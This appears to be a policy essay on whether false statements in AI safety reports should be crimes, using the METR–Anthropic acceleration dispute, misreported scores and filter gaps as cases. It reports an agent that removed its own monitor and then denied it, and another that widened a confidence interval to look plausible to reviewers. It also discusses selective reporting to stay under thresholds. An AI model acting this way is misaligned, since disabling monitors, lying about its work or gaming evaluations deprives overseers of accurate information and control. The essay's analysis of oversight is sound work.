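The weak test is the most worrying case for a regulator. A developer that stops testing after the plain prompt can accurately report a score of 22, even if it stopped there because it expected a bad result from the fifth set-up. Its report would be false only if it also claimed that 22 was the model's full ability, and a prosecutor would then have to prove that someone at the company knew the model could do better.

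In the last row, the developer might argue that few criminals could afford to train the model as its staff did. Other experts might find that absurd, but readers can judge the score for themselves. The framework could also be unclear about which result counts. The five scores average 39.6, so a developer could correctly say that the model was below the threshold "on average".

A developer can report selectively even with a single set-up. Suppose a model solves 55% of such tasks in the long run, and the developer runs the 100-task test five times. Each run has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50 by luck, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the five does. A developer that reports only its lowest run could therefore publish a real score below its threshold about half the time, even though the model's long-run rate is above it.

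### METR and Anthropic on the speed of AI research

The best-documented dispute of 2026 was over a judgement. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI development. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can reach this threshold by making two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup.

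In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

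METR therefore concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner notes, though, that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

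This was a disagreement over how to describe an uncertain estimate, and METR did not find deceit. The public statement was also consistent with METR's figure of 1.97, which is less than two.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact size of the speed-up was hard to state. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

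The published numbers also leave plenty of room for disagreement. METR's main estimate was that scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thought the public evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra, 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

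On November 10 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A forecast made in November doesn't make the August statement false.

No prosecutor could prove beyond reasonable doubt that "less than two" was false when people with access to the private data disagree about it. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if a company's internal report gave a central estimate of three and its public report said "less than two", with the internal report as the main evidence. Reviewers can spot such a gap only if they see both versions, as METR also did for an earlier Anthropic report (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)).

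The answer also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A company that published only the first figure would be acting much like the developer that left out its fifth score. In this case, the public assessment included the internal models.

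### Wrong scores, missing answers and filters that were off

Errors in other reports were much easier to establish. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) revised the scores it had published for its GPT-6 Astra model on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. There is no sign that anyone knew the first scores were wrong when OpenAI published them, so an ordinary false-statement offence wouldn't apply. A sensible regulator would want the company to correct the figures quickly.

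According to METR (2026), an earlier Anthropic report, from February, counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also found the evidence in that part of the report inadequate. Anyone with the survey responses could verify the counting error, but the adequacy of the evidence is a matter of judgement. METR had no complaint about the presentation once it took account of Anthropic's planned changes (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026), but it still doubted that surveys of this kind produce well-calibrated answers.

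Claims about safeguards can be just as checkable. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier and changed a previous risk rating because of it, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a developer unaware of such a gap had told a regulator that its filters covered every chat, the statement would have been false, but not knowingly so.

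By contrast, it would be very hard to prove or disprove OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, meaning roughly that it does more of what people intend. OpenAI supports the statement with a new set of evaluations. Someone could check whether Astra scored higher on these tests, but a critic can accept every score and still doubt that the tests measure alignment, so a court would be judging a scientific argument.

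### Who knows about a lie that an AI agent wrote

In all these examples, a person is assumed to have written the report. That assumption is already becoming unsafe, because AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) do much of the work that such reports describe. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software. The August risk report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

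OpenAI described a false statement by an agent in October 2026. While moving a program, the agent removed its monitoring software to match a reference version. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the agent ran on GPT-6 Astra and that the user was a human programmer. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

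Suppose the programmer had believed the agent and written in a safety report that the monitor was running. The report would be false, but the programmer would not have known. The agent can't be a defendant, because criminal law applies to people and companies. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees know, but no court appears to have decided whether an agent's internal records also count as the company's knowledge, so there might be nobody to prosecute for the false report.

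A person who uses an agent to lie is in a much weaker position. Section 2 of Title 18 treats anyone who wilfully causes another to commit a prohibited act as if they had done it themselves. A manager who told an agent to delete the fifth score would be as guilty as one who deleted it by hand. A manager who says only "get this model ready for release" and doesn't ask how the agent did it would be harder to prosecute. Prosecutors could argue deliberate ignorance, as they did against the engineering manager at Davis-Besse, but they would need to show that the manager suspected the truth and chose not to look, not merely that the manager was careless.

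Agents can also produce evidence that looks better than it is. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, describes an agent at Anthropic that had cheated on a task. The agent widened a confidence interval so that the result would "look plausible", and its reasoning referred to human review. Such reasoning would be excellent proof of intent if a technician had altered a wastewater result this way, but coming from an agent it proves only that the record is unreliable.

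A certification could deal with part of this problem. The signer of a discharge monitoring report relies on asking the people who gathered the data. The signer of an AI report could instead certify that staff had compared the agent's account with logs that the agent could not edit. If nobody had made that comparison, the certification would be false regardless of what the agent wrote, and a person would know it was false.

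### Arguments over criminal penalties

Supporters of a specific crime can argue that current penalties are inconsistent. The operator of a small sewage works risks two years in prison for a false ammonia figure, while a frontier developer that publishes an invented score in California risks a fine it can easily afford. A personal penalty would also apply to the people who decide what goes into the report. And governments will often depend on the developer's own data, at least until they can test unreleased models themselves.

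One objection is that criminal penalties would encourage developers to test less. If staff never try the fifth set-up, the company's highest score really is 46, and everyone can sign the report honestly. Water permits address this problem by requiring the samples, so skipping one is itself a breach. AI law would similarly need a minimum standard of testing. Otherwise, the new crime could make reports more honest but less informative.

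Developers could also write more vaguely. A statement such as "We consider the risk acceptable" is almost impossible to disprove, and lawyers would probably prefer it to a table of scores. A required form with specific questions would limit this vagueness, although developers would still control the discussion around the answers.

The effect on voluntary disclosure is harder to fix. Mowshowitz praised the August report for including alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. OpenAI likewise published the account of its agent's false denial. Companies may stop publishing such things if prosecutors can search them for mistakes. The law could limit the crime to required records and protect anyone who promptly corrects an error. That would leave many misleading blog posts to civil law, which is probably an acceptable tradeoff.

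Junior staff could be blamed. False-reporting cases under the Clean Water Act were mostly against individuals. In the Davis-Besse case, juries convicted two employees, but no court convicted the company. An AI researcher who formats a table may know less about a missing score than the executive who decided to omit it. Requiring a senior signer would help, but executives can still deliberately avoid learning things, so the signer would need a duty to ask specific questions and keep a record of the answers.

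The most serious objection is that an honest report may have no consequences. Suppose the developer reports all five scores, including the 61, then raises the threshold in its framework to 70. It has reported truthfully and is still selling the dangerous model. A discharge monitoring report is useful mainly because the discharges it covers are subject to a permit limit, and the accurate audits in Gujarat worked mostly through the threat of serious penalties.

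Accurate reports would still have some value without such a limit. Customers, insurers and other governments could act on them, and legislators need to know what models can do before they can write a sensible limit. The economic models also suggest that starting with reporting has an advantage, because a developer that faces no ban has less to lose by admitting to the score of 61. The incentive to lie would grow once a law blocked release at a score of 50, so penalties and checks would have to become stronger too.

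On balance, the case for treating false statements as a crime is strong only for statements about which tests staff ran, what the scores were, and which safeguards were switched on, but weak for statements about how dangerous a model is.

### Making false reports easier to prove

**A duty to report every run** would best address the missing fifth score, because leaving it out would make the report false. "Every run" needs a careful definition, because engineers repeat tests constantly while fixing faults, and the important run would be hard to find in a list of thousands of broken ones. A better rule would require the developer to file a test plan in advance, then report every run in the plan and explain any it excluded. The developer would also have to report any extra runs that crossed a threshold.

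Prescribed methods would help with weak tests, but AI tests can become obsolete in months, whereas methods for measuring ammonia stay useful for decades. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had already saturated by August, according to rud.is, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart. Developers might also train their models on a test they know the models must pass. Regulators could instead prescribe a minimum effort, such as the tools, attempts and computing time that testers must give the model, and let the tasks change.

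Keeping logs is less expensive and less controversial. If a developer had to keep the model, prompts, settings and raw outputs for several years, an investigator could check whether a score was invented or find one that was omitted. A separate system should record the logs, since an agent that can remove its own monitor could presumably edit its own log. Developers would also have to protect the stored models from theft, which is a serious burden when a model is dangerous.

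Direct questions may be the simplest improvement. METR used an "assurance checklist" when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading (METR's *Progress Report* (2025)). The legal benefit could be larger, because a developer can publish four scores without saying anything false, but if a regulator asks whether any set-up crossed the threshold, it can't truthfully answer "no" when one did. Congress could ask such questions now, and section 1001 covers knowing lies in authorised congressional investigations. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

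If a named senior executive signs the report, it is easier to prove that the signer knew a statement was false, but only if the executive certifies facts they can check. An executive could reasonably certify that the list of runs is complete, but requiring them to certify that the model is safe would revive the dispute over SB 1047.

Repeating the tests is the strongest check on a score, but outside reviewers have rarely had the access to do this on unreleased models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, reading internal data and interviewing employees, but they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it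 made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

An evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment but did receive free use of the company's models. METR also needs companies to grant it access. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a METR pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and URIBurner indicates that a company could have withdrawn without public notice. An evaluator that relies on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, as Gujarat's auditors did with the plants that hired them.

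California's new framework for verification organisations and its registry of auditors could make outside checks more routine, but a registry alone doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on it. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 comes closer to the Gujarat reforms because the state would assign the evaluators. A central fund could pay them, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests.

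Finding enough evaluators is difficult. Gujarat had engineering colleges that could repeat a smoke test, but far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model. One of them, METR, has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. A rule excluding everyone with past ties to a developer could therefore leave a government with hardly anyone to assign.
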